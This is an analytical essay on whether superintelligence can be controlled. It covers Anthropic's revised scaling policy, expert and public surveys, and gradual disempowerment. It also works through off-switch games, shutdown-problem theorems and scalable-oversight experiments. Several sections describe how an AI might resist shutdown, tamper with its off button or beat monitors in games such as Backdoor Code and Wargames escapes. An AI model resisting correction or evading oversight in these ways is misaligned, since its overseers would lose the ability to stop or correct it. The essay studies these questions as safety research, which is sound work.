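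Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. One executive justified the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor relayed in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also cited thresholds that had proved harder to read than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

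Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that even the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

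Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it had a significant lead or strong evidence that its competitors had robust safeguards. If competitors are moving ahead with weaker safeguards, it "will not necessarily delay", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*. Anthropic is therefore least likely to pause in a close race against careless rivals, when a pause would be most useful.

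Version 3.0 also changed the rules on recursive self-improvement. Under the old policy, the next threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached it, the company would have had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic no longer promises an affirmative case, but it recommends that the whole industry produce a "strong argument" at the new threshold.

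Such a document is a kind of safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to decisions about development, including training. That matters for superintelligence because a system might do harm inside the company before anyone decides whether to release it. Aguirre also relies on safety cases but wants independent groups and public agencies to audit them. A company that judges its own case can find the argument convincing because it wants to launch the product.

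Anthropic has replaced the pause commitment with non-binding safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks from its models, including some it has not released. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not have kept. They still object that Anthropic is mostly "grading its own homework", since outside review of the reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. Outsiders can now see more of the work, but they have gained no power to slow or stop it. The law now requires some disclosure as well. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice.

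According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no AI company can slow down alone without some input from regulators. If they are right, a company's own policy may let outsiders see its work, but it is up to governments to limit the pace. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should then press harder for regulation, since it seems to have done less so far than its own reasoning implies it should.

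### Whether scientists agree

Surveys of researchers are better evidence of how near the Statement's first condition is to being met than its signatures are, because people who disagree do not sign. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran the largest such survey at the time, with 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 10%. Others answered a broader question, about AI causing such an outcome in any way, and their median was 5%.

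Those two figures are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and so cannot be more likely than all of them combined. The wording evidently affected the answers, even though the respondents work on AI for a living.

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, addressed controllability more directly. He found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. While 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some of the disagreement comes from experts who don't know the other side's arguments.

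There is no broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. It is harder to say what would count as one, because agreement about the risk is not enough. If every researcher put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, they would agree completely, but hardly anyone would call the project safe.

### Whether the public agrees

Americans have answered direct questions about building such systems in two polls. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, covered 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covered 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026.

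| Poll | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | How should superhuman AI be developed? | Never: 30%. Only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe: 34%. Through normal business processes or as quickly as possible: 16% |
| Bryson Gillette | Do you support an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe? | Support: 64% |
| AI Policy Institute | Should companies hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can demonstrate control? | Agree: 82%. Disagree: 8% |
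| AI Policy Institute | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation? | Ban: 63%. No regulation: 17% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | Ban: 21%. Standards: 66% |

On these figures the second condition is not met either, at least in the United States, where about 4% of the world's people live. But campaigners have claimed more than the numbers support. Hardin reports that 64% think superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that group into 34% who would wait for confirmation and 30% who never want it. Scientific agreement alone would not satisfy the second group. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, said that 95% of Americans "don't want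 a race to superintelligence". Only 5% chose to develop it as quickly as possible, but the other 95% include people who were unsure or were content to leave it to normal business.

The same ban wins by 46 points against one alternative and loses by 45 against another. The AI Policy Institute takes this to mean that voters are mainly rejecting the absence of rules, which seems right. In the 82% question, respondents only had to agree or disagree with a statement. Nobody asked them how long they would wait, or whether they would still wait if China did not.

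People will also answer questions about things they have never considered. George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of Cincinnati whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion, although no such law existed. Superintelligence is at least a real proposal, and both Bryson Gillette and the AI Policy Institute explained the choices to respondents. The polls therefore partly measure reactions to those explanations. Bryson Gillette told respondents that superhuman AI might arrive within months or weeks of expert-level AI, which not everyone accepts. In 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated support for a pause at 51% with more neutral wording, while a YouGov version that also mentioned the opposing view got 60%.

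Better-informed people seem more worried. In Bryson Gillette's sample, 72% of those who scored highest on a test of AI knowledge wanted superhuman AI developed only after it was confirmed safe, or never, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. Part of this gap comes from the test itself, which counted people as knowledgeable if they knew that existing AI can deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Anyone who believes those things has a reason to worry. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development.

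International scientific organisations were the top choice to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and then the AI companies. The lowest scorers put the companies first. One respondent in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The AI Policy Institute found that 62% preferred government-led standards, while 24% preferred company-led ones. A Pew survey from April 2025, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. These answers concern who should set the rules for development. People might want scientists to set safety standards without wanting them to control the finished system.

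Polls like these are good evidence that Americans do not want companies to build superintelligence without rules. But most respondents have not had to think about what they would give up under a particular rule, so the polls are weak evidence of public support for any specific one.

### Losing control without a rebellion

The limits discussed so far apply mainly to developers and their systems. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity could lose control even if no system rebelled, because people kept adopting AI wherever it was useful.

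Economies and governments serve people because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If a state depends on its citizens' work, even rulers who care nothing for them have to keep them reasonably healthy and cooperative.

If AI systems become cheaper and better than people at most of that work, a firm that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that replaces them, and a government that keeps its human officials will fall behind its rivals. Each has a reason to switch even if its leaders would prefer that nobody did. As institutions come to need people less, they have less reason to look after them. Power workers, for example, can make an energy minister negotiate by threatening to strike, but the threat stops working once an AI system runs the grid,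 even if the system obeys every order.

A loss of control in one area can make further losses harder to resist in others. The owners of automated firms can spend their profits on lobbying, and voters may learn about the results from AI-written news. By the time most people object, they may have few ways to change anything.

Mowshowitz similarly predicts that even if developers solved alignment, competition would lead people to give AI systems more and more authority "because that is the locally effective thing to do".

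Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make each system do what its user intended. People could then ask their own systems to warn them and defend their interests. He worried more about a few people using AI to seize power. His reply is convincing where the danger is that nobody notices, but less so about competition, because a worker with an excellent adviser may understand exactly how he is losing his job and still be unable to prevent it. He would need help from other workers, or from a government that still listened to him.

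Pensioners are another challenge to the argument. Most no longer work, yet democracies still treat them fairly well because they vote, own property and have families, so perhaps everyone could live like that. But pensioners live among people whose work the state still needs and who expect to grow old themselves. If nobody's work mattered, votes and property would have to protect everyone without that support.

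Kulveit and colleagues use oil states as a comparison, but the evidence from them is mixed. Governments funded by oil need less from their citizens and often listen to them less. Norway, however, was a firmly established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. The comparison supports the claim that a government's dependence on its people matters, but it also suggests that institutions can survive losing that dependence if they are already strong enough. No country has yet tried to do without most of its people's labour, so the argument remains a plausible forecast with little direct evidence.

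If it is right, inspecting laboratories and capping computing power would not be enough, although a cap might slow the process by keeping AI systems less capable. Somebody would also have to monitor how much institutions still depended on people, for instance by tracking the share of national income that goes to workers. A developer's safety case covers what a particular system might do, so it would be unlikely to reveal a fall in wages.

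## What mathematical results say about controllability

A proof that a system will never harm anyone would make its safety case hard to dispute. Computer scientists and philosophers have studied whether such proofs are possible and whether a capable machine would have any reason to let people switch it off. Their theorems describe machines and people far simpler than real ones, so most of the disagreement is about the assumptions.

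### A checker for every program

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that nobody can build a tool that correctly determines, for every program and any input data, whether running the program on that data would harm people.

The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, so the prediction would be wrong.

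The rest of the proof is short:

1. Assume that the harm checker exists.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*.
3. Write a new program that runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the outside world, and afterwards does something that harms people.
4. The new program harms people only if *T* finishes, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
5. Ask the checker about the new program. Its answer also settles whether *T* finishes.
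6. No procedure can settle that for every *T* and *I*, so the harm checker cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine can run any program on any input and can take at least one harmful action. It follows that no single procedure can always stop a superintelligence when it would do harm and let it run otherwise.

This result concerns predicting harm in advance. It applies to one of Aguirre's five properties, the ability to set boundaries. It doesn't apply to the ability to override a system or shut it down, because a program may still stop when someone unplugs it even if nobody can predict its behavior.

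### What the proof leaves open

The same proof applies to ordinary programs, such as payroll software. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs that haven't been proven safe, and that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, but their theorem gives no reason to treat a superintelligence differently from other software.

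*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), points out that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Alfonseca and colleagues unintentionally supply a better example when they discuss "busy beavers", tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. They note that no general procedure can identify these programs. The record-holding program with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other candidates remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved them all and proved that the record stands.

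A checker could also approve a program only when it finds a proof of safety, and reject everything else. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject some harmless ones, which Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment does not allow. Regulators might still accept such a checker, since they already bar an aircraft from carrying passengers until it is certified.

Developers could also restrict what they build. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, which means proving that a program meets a specification, works for narrow classes of program such as train scheduling. They think machines that tackle epidemics or climate change would have to be too general to verify this way. CSER replies that even a very capable system need not run arbitrary programs, because the problems people care about are not arbitrary. This seems right, but it may not help much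 in practice. A neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word it produces, so it is easy to prove that it will finish the word. It is hard to work out from the network's billions of numbers what it will write and what readers will do in response.

People could also accept less than certainty. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks could leave an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". Another option is to check only a limited period. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no procedure can decide, for every machine, whether it will ever resist correction, but claims that a checker can efficiently settle the question for a fixed number of steps. This claim looks too strong as stated, because he requires the probability of a violation to be exactly zero. Sampling possible runs can show that a fault is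 rare, but it can miss a fault that appears in one run in a trillion.

### Yampolskiy's wider argument

Yampolskiy wants a broader impossibility result. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says "impossible" can mean either that something has been proved impossible from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that". Yampolskiy says he aims for a proof. He gathers evidence from many fields that people cannot fully predict, explain or verify the behaviour of a more intelligent system, and concludes that they cannot fully control it.

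He also offers a short logical argument against explicit control, in which a machine does exactly what it is told. A machine ordered to "Disobey!" can't obey without disobeying, or disobey without obeying. But this only shows that some sentences phrased as orders are impossible to carry out. A sergeant would not lose control of his platoon by giving it the same order.

Yampolskiy studies the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that controlled it would also work in easier cases. That is a good reason to look for a solution there, but a proof that the worst case can't be controlled doesn't rule out controlling weaker systems. He agrees that people fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and leaves the cases in between to future work. Those cases include the restricted systems that Suleyman and Aguirre would prefer.

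His argument about the burden of proof is stronger. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing heavily in it, and he found no proof or rigorous argument that anyone can control a superintelligence. This is a fair complaint against companies that promise permanent control, though it does not show that control is impossible.

### Proofs that come with the program

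Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro are more hopeful in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They propose running powerful AI only if it comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets stated safety requirements. Checking a proof is mechanical, even if finding it may take enormous intelligence. An untrusted superintelligence could therefore write both the program and the proof, and a small checker that people understand would accept or reject them. Unlike Good's idea of asking the machine, this plan does not depend on trusting the machine's answer. Tegmark and Omohundro would also build chips that run only programs that have a valid proof.

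This plan requires specifying what to prove and then proving it. The machine-checkable version of Claude's Riemann proof makes the second step more believable, since it shows that AI systems can now write very long formal proofs. The first step remains open to an objection Andrew Dickson made in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024): proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear happen in the physical world, which nobody can model accurately enough.

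Suppose the energy minister's engineers prove that a program will never open the circuit breaker that supplies a hospital. If a contractor has wired the hospital to a different breaker, the hospital can still lose power even though the proof is correct. Something similar happened with seL4, a small operating-system kernel of roughly 9,000 lines of code. Researchers spent years proving that it does what its specification says, but the proof relied on the processor working as documented. In 2018 other researchers disclosed Meltdown, a processor flaw that let programs read memory they should not have been able to reach, and seL4's developers had to add a defence.

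Proofs are most useful for limits that engineers can state in terms of the machine itself, such as which files a program can open or which chips it can run on. Carlsmith calls this kind of limit option control. A rule against manipulating a government minister is much harder to write down, and a system that could talk to her might achieve its goals that way without opening any forbidden files.

### Ashby's law

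The minister also has fewer moves than the system she is supposed to control. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, which he set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), puts a limit on what she can achieve. Variety, for Ashby, is the number of different states that something can be in. Suppose 12 different faults can strike a power grid, an operator has three possible responses, and any one response would lead to a different outcome for each fault. Then

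$$\text{variety of outcomes}\;\ge\;\frac{\text{variety of disturbances}}{\text{variety of responses}}=\frac{12}{3}=4.$$

However cleverly she responds, she cannot reduce the possible outcomes below four. To guarantee a single outcome she would need 12 responses.

A slow controller has the same problem over time. If the minister picks one of eight plans each week, she makes the equivalent of three yes-or-no choices. A system that makes 1,000 independent yes-or-no adjustments to the grid every hour makes 168,000 a week, so she cannot determine most of what it does.

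But she doesn't need to, because she wants the lights on, and a vast number of grid settings achieve that. She can also choose a good deputy and let the deputy supply the variety, as the slow chief executive does. Ashby's law also assumes that the same response gives different outcomes for different disturbances. An off switch is designed to break this assumption, because it stops the system whatever the system was doing. One simple action can then be enough, unless the system can respond to the attempt to use the switch. The law therefore applies mainly to control as Chin and colleagues define it, which requires people to set goals and reliably achieve them. It makes close supervision of a superintelligence look hopeless but gives little reason to doubt broad instructions combined with a working off switch.

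### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine would leave its off switch alone. The machine's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately without consulting her, propose the action and wait for her decision, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0.

Suppose the action is worth +40 with probability 0.6 and −30 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

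$$0.6\times40-0.4\times30=12.$$

If the machine waits, a human who always judges correctly approves the good action and blocks the bad one. Waiting is then worth $0.6\times40=24$, so the machine gains 12 by deferring to her. Now suppose she makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, in either direction. Waiting is worth

$$24(1-e)-12e=24-36e,$$

which is more than 12 only while *e* is below 1/3.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | The machine defers while |
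|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 24 − 36*e* | *e* is below 33.3% |
| 95% | 36.5 | 38 − 39.5*e* | *e* is below about 3.8% |

A machine that is 95% sure therefore ignores anyone who is wrong more than about one time in 26. As it learns more about what people want, it will be sure more often.

The flat error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She approves an action worth *U* with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where *e* is here the mathematical constant and a larger β means worse judgement. If β is 20, she wrongly blocks the good action 12% of the time and wrongly approves the bad one 18% of the time. For the machine that is 60% sure, waiting is worth about 19, which is more than acting is worth, so it waits. For the machine that is 95% sure, waiting is worth about 33, which is less than acting is worth,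 so it acts without her.

People would sometimes want a machine that its user can't switch off. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. Designers also can't simply make a machine as unsure as possible about what people want, because it would then not be much use to them.

The game covers two of Aguirre's properties, override and shutdown, and relies on the machine's motives to secure them. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, identifies one especially generous assumption, that the machine and the human want the same thing. A machine that only wanted paperclips would learn nothing useful from the human's decision to switch it off, and would have a reason to stop her.

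The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop that assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. Each of the four combinations is equally likely:

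| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user should approve only when she has the new system, and the average result is 1. If the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code can do little damage, the average rises to 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes acts without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

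The assistant could always defer if it could tell the user everything it had seen. A superintelligence could not tell the minister everything it knew in a weekly meeting, or even in her lifetime. Garber and colleagues also found cases in which the machine deferred less when the human was better informed or had a limited channel of communication with it. Better oversight may therefore not always make a machine more willing to be overseen.

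### Why corrigibility is hard to specify

The machine in the off-switch game accepts correction only when it expects the correction to be right. People would also like a machine that accepts correction when it thinks they are wrong. *Corrigibility* (Nate Soares and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for such a machine. It should tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, avoid deceiving or manipulating its programmers, repair its safety measures when they break, and preserve these behaviors as it changes and in any systems it builds.

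They examined a method called utility indifference, an idea of the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Suppose a grid system values running at 50 and being shut down at 10, so it would gain from blocking its switch. Its designers add a bonus of 40 for being shut down, and the bonus adjusts whenever the system's prospects change. If *p* is the chance that someone presses the switch, the system expects

$$p\,(10+40)+(1-p)\times50=50.$$

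The chance that the switch will be pressed no longer matters to the system, so it has no reason to put resources into blocking or pressing the switch.

An indifferent agent also has no reason to use any resources to keep the switch working. If the wire breaks, the agent leaves it broken. It will run a new cable through the switch box if that saves a little money, and it may build a helper with no switch at all. Its expected total is the same as if nobody ever pressed the switch, so it plans as though nobody will, and may start work that is dangerous to abandon halfway. Soares and colleagues recognised that indifference falls short of corrigibility and left the problem open.

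In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley narrowed the task to designing a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its job well. He proved that machines satisfying some ordinary-looking conditions will often fail at this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) lists the six assumptions behind one of Thornley's theorems. Most are standard principles of rational choice, such as that a machine that prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*. The sixth is that the machine has no preference about whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

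Under these assumptions, a machine that prefers to keep running will try to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers to be off will try to get it pressed. Take the grid system without its bonus, and suppose there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 30, while tampering that cuts the chance to 10% is worth 46. Thornley also proved that patience makes the problem worse, because a machine that cares more about the future will give up more to tamper.

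### Machines that don't care how long they run

A machine that is indifferent between running and shutdown because it values each at 50 will start to protect itself if the value of running rises even to 51. Thornley's remedy is a machine that can't rank every pair of outcomes, as people often can't. Someone torn between becoming a doctor and a musician usually stays torn if the orchestra offers another £100 a year. Thornley wants machines to have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such a machine would prefer a good day's work to a bad one, but would have no preference between a day's work and a week's, even if the week became slightly more rewarding.

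Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents along these lines. The agents moved around a small grid collecting coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. Their reward fell if they kept choosing games of the same length. They learned to vary the length at random while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

Thorstad objects that these preferences make an agent perform worse. If a short game offers one coin and a long game 100, an ordinary agent always takes the 100, while this one averages 50.5. A grid controller with such preferences might not charge its own backup battery. That may be acceptable in a machine that won't resist shutdown, depending on how likely resistance would otherwise be. Thorstad thinks the theorems give little reason to expect resistance where it would matter most.

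He compares the machine to his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. Similarly, a machine may prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once somebody asks. An urgent request is also evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train a machine never to tamper with its button. Thorstad answers that a machine that doesn't always do what people want is still far from one that causes a catastrophe after people have begged it to stop.

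He is right that the theorem doesn't establish the second. But his reply depends on the machine caring at least a little about what people want, and people want an off switch partly in case it doesn't.

Thorstad's criticism of another result is more convincing. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) considered what a machine might do in situations it never met in training, assuming that it is equally likely to have learned any set of values that fits its training. If a set of values favours shutdown in the new situation, swapping the value of being off with the value of a state in which the machine can carry on gives a set that would make a sufficiently patient machine refuse to shut down. If there are nine such states, at most about one in ten of the possible sets of values favours shutdown. Thorstad points out that on the same assumption, a machine that had learned not to steal goats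 and garden snakes would have no particular reason to leave an albino snake alone, but present-day models generalise much better than that.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi tries to meet all of Soares and colleagues' conditions by giving the machine five separate scores. They reward, in order of importance, waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. If the task score runs from −10 to 10, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough in the simplest version of his model. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so bypassing the human lowers the machine's weighted total by 86. The most it could gain on the last three scores combined is 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so it waits.

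The guarantee for a long series of decisions is much weaker than it looks, because it covers only machines that give little weight to the future. Nayebi assumes that three safety margins all exceed a threshold that depends on γ, the weight the machine gives to the next step relative to the present one. By his definitions, one margin is smaller than the fourth weight, while the threshold is more than 8γ/(1 − γ) times that weight. The margin can exceed the threshold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the step after next gets less than 1/81 of the weight of the present one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the patient planners that Thornley's theorems make worrying.

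Nayebi's machine also waits for approval every time it can. That gives the minister real power to override and stop it, but she would have to approve thousands of grid adjustments an hour. The proof that she benefits also assumes that she blocks every action she should expect to be harmful. *The Oversight Game* (2025) aims to reduce this burden by having the machine learn to refer risky decisions to a human and act alone on safe ones. But she then depends on the machine to recognise which decisions are risky.

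*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines these approaches. It models the shutdown problem as a version of the game in which a machine tries to help someone whose wishes it doesn't fully know. The title also refers to gaps in preferences, like those in Thornley's proposal, and to priorities that no amount of lower-ranked benefit can outweigh, which is the effect Nayebi wants from his weights.

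All these designs have to keep working through recursive self-improvement. Nayebi's guarantee depends on every system the machine builds inheriting the same five scores. Gans suggests that a machine might avoid building a stronger system because it would face the same control problem as its makers. In his model, a paperclip-making machine can gain power only by switching on a second machine that specialises in acquiring it. The second machine would keep everything for itself, so the first never switches it on. This result depends on the first machine being unable to give the second its own goals. A superintelligence might be much better at that than people are, and it would then have little reason to avoid building a successor, which people would also have to control.

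## What experiments on current models say

To test ways of overseeing a superintelligence, researchers have a weaker AI system supervise a stronger one and vary the gap in ability between them. The weaker system stands in for people and the stronger one for the superintelligence. The researchers know the right answers, so they can count the overseer's mistakes, which people overseeing a real superintelligence often couldn't do.

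### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues on OpenAI's Superalignment team set out the standard version of this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small language model on a task and used it to label new examples. Some of the labels were wrong, but they trained a much larger model on them as if they were all correct. They also trained another copy of the large model on the true answers to show the best it could do. The largest models' initial training had used about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest models'.

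They measured success as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the large model trained on true answers 90%. The student has closed 15 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as the large model trained on true answers.

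| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About half when a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4 | Rewarding the student's confidence, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the gap was small | Working up through models of intermediate size |
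| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training without labels, though most of the gap remained |

A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a lot from its initial training. A model that can write complicated software probably also has some idea whether a program does what its user asked, so a weak teacher may only need to bring that knowledge out. This is encouraging for oversight, but the results were worst at predicting what people prefer, the task closest to alignment because companies use such predictions to train their chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models without further advances.

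The confidence method rewarded the student for keeping its confident answers when the teacher disagreed. That helps when the student is right, but a confidently wrong student would also ignore good corrections, much like the machine in the off-switch game that is 95% sure and acts without asking.

Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder. The training data for their large models already included a great deal of human-level work, whereas people have written no superhuman work for a superintelligence to learn from. Future models will be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may learn to copy their overseers' mistakes more easily.

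Later experiments and theory have clarified when a student model stops outperforming its weaker teacher. More supervision from the teacher can reduce the student's advantage. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), large students beat smaller teachers only when they saw a limited amount of the teachers' output, and with enough of it they only matched the teachers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why an intermediate number of labels can work best. The student also needs to have learned the harder skill beforehand. In the model that *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses, the teacher adds a specialised skill to a harder, more general one that the student already has, and too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the harder skill.

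Teachers are also less useful on unfamiliar material. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), students recovered less of the gap when teachers labelled data unlike their own training data. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes using the teacher's internal signals to decide which of its labels to trust. Human overseers would be judging unfamiliar work most of the time, so a similar method could help them if an equivalent signal were found in people.

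### Oversight against an opponent

The students in these experiments had no reason to fool their teachers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) gives the overseen model a reason by treating oversight as a game. A "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini", which is usually the more capable player.

They measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard's rating is $E_G$ and Houdini's is $E_H$, the Guard wins with probability

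$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal players win half the time each. If Houdini is 400 points ahead, the Guard wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Each AI model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and separate ratings for playing Guard and Houdini in each game. A model's skill at a game may stay flat until the model is capable enough to play properly, then improve with general capability, and level off once there is nothing left to learn, as in noughts and crosses. So two models 400 points apart in general rating can be more or less than 400 points apart in a particular game.

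| Game | The Guard's job | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find a hidden killer by talking and voting | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would get half the debates right, so 51.7% is hardly better than no oversight. More capable judges did better, and more capable debaters gained no advantage over them. In the code game, extra capability helped the attackers more than the inspectors. More capable attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

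### Overseeing in steps

People might be able to oversee a much stronger model in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of stages for each game.

For example, suppose the final system is 1,000 points more capable than the first trusted model, and the game favours the Guard by 600 points when the players are equally capable. Suppose also that game ratings rise point for point with general ones. If the first trusted model oversees the final system directly, the Guard is 400 points behind. With five stages of 200 points each, the Guard is 400 points ahead at every stage.

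| Stages | Guard's chance at each stage | Chance that every stage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9% |
| 2 | 64.0% | 41% |
| 5 | 90.9% | 62% |
| 10 | 94.7% | 58% |

Smaller stages make each check easier but add more checks that can fail. In this example, five or six stages work best, but the chain still fails more than a third of the time. If the game doesn't favour the Guard, extra stages lower its chances, because it is more likely to lose than win each stage and has to win them all. In the code game, two stages were best over a certain range of gaps. Beyond that range, the attackers' advantage was too great, and a single stage gave the Guard its best odds, though they were still poor.

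Engels and colleagues calculated the results for these chains from separate games and never ran a whole chain. They also assumed that the stages were independent, although a weakness in one trusted model might carry over to the next. Their Houdinis were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and those models are old by late 2026. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the finding that oversight depends on whether added capability helps the overseer or the opponent more.

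### Claude as an alignment researcher

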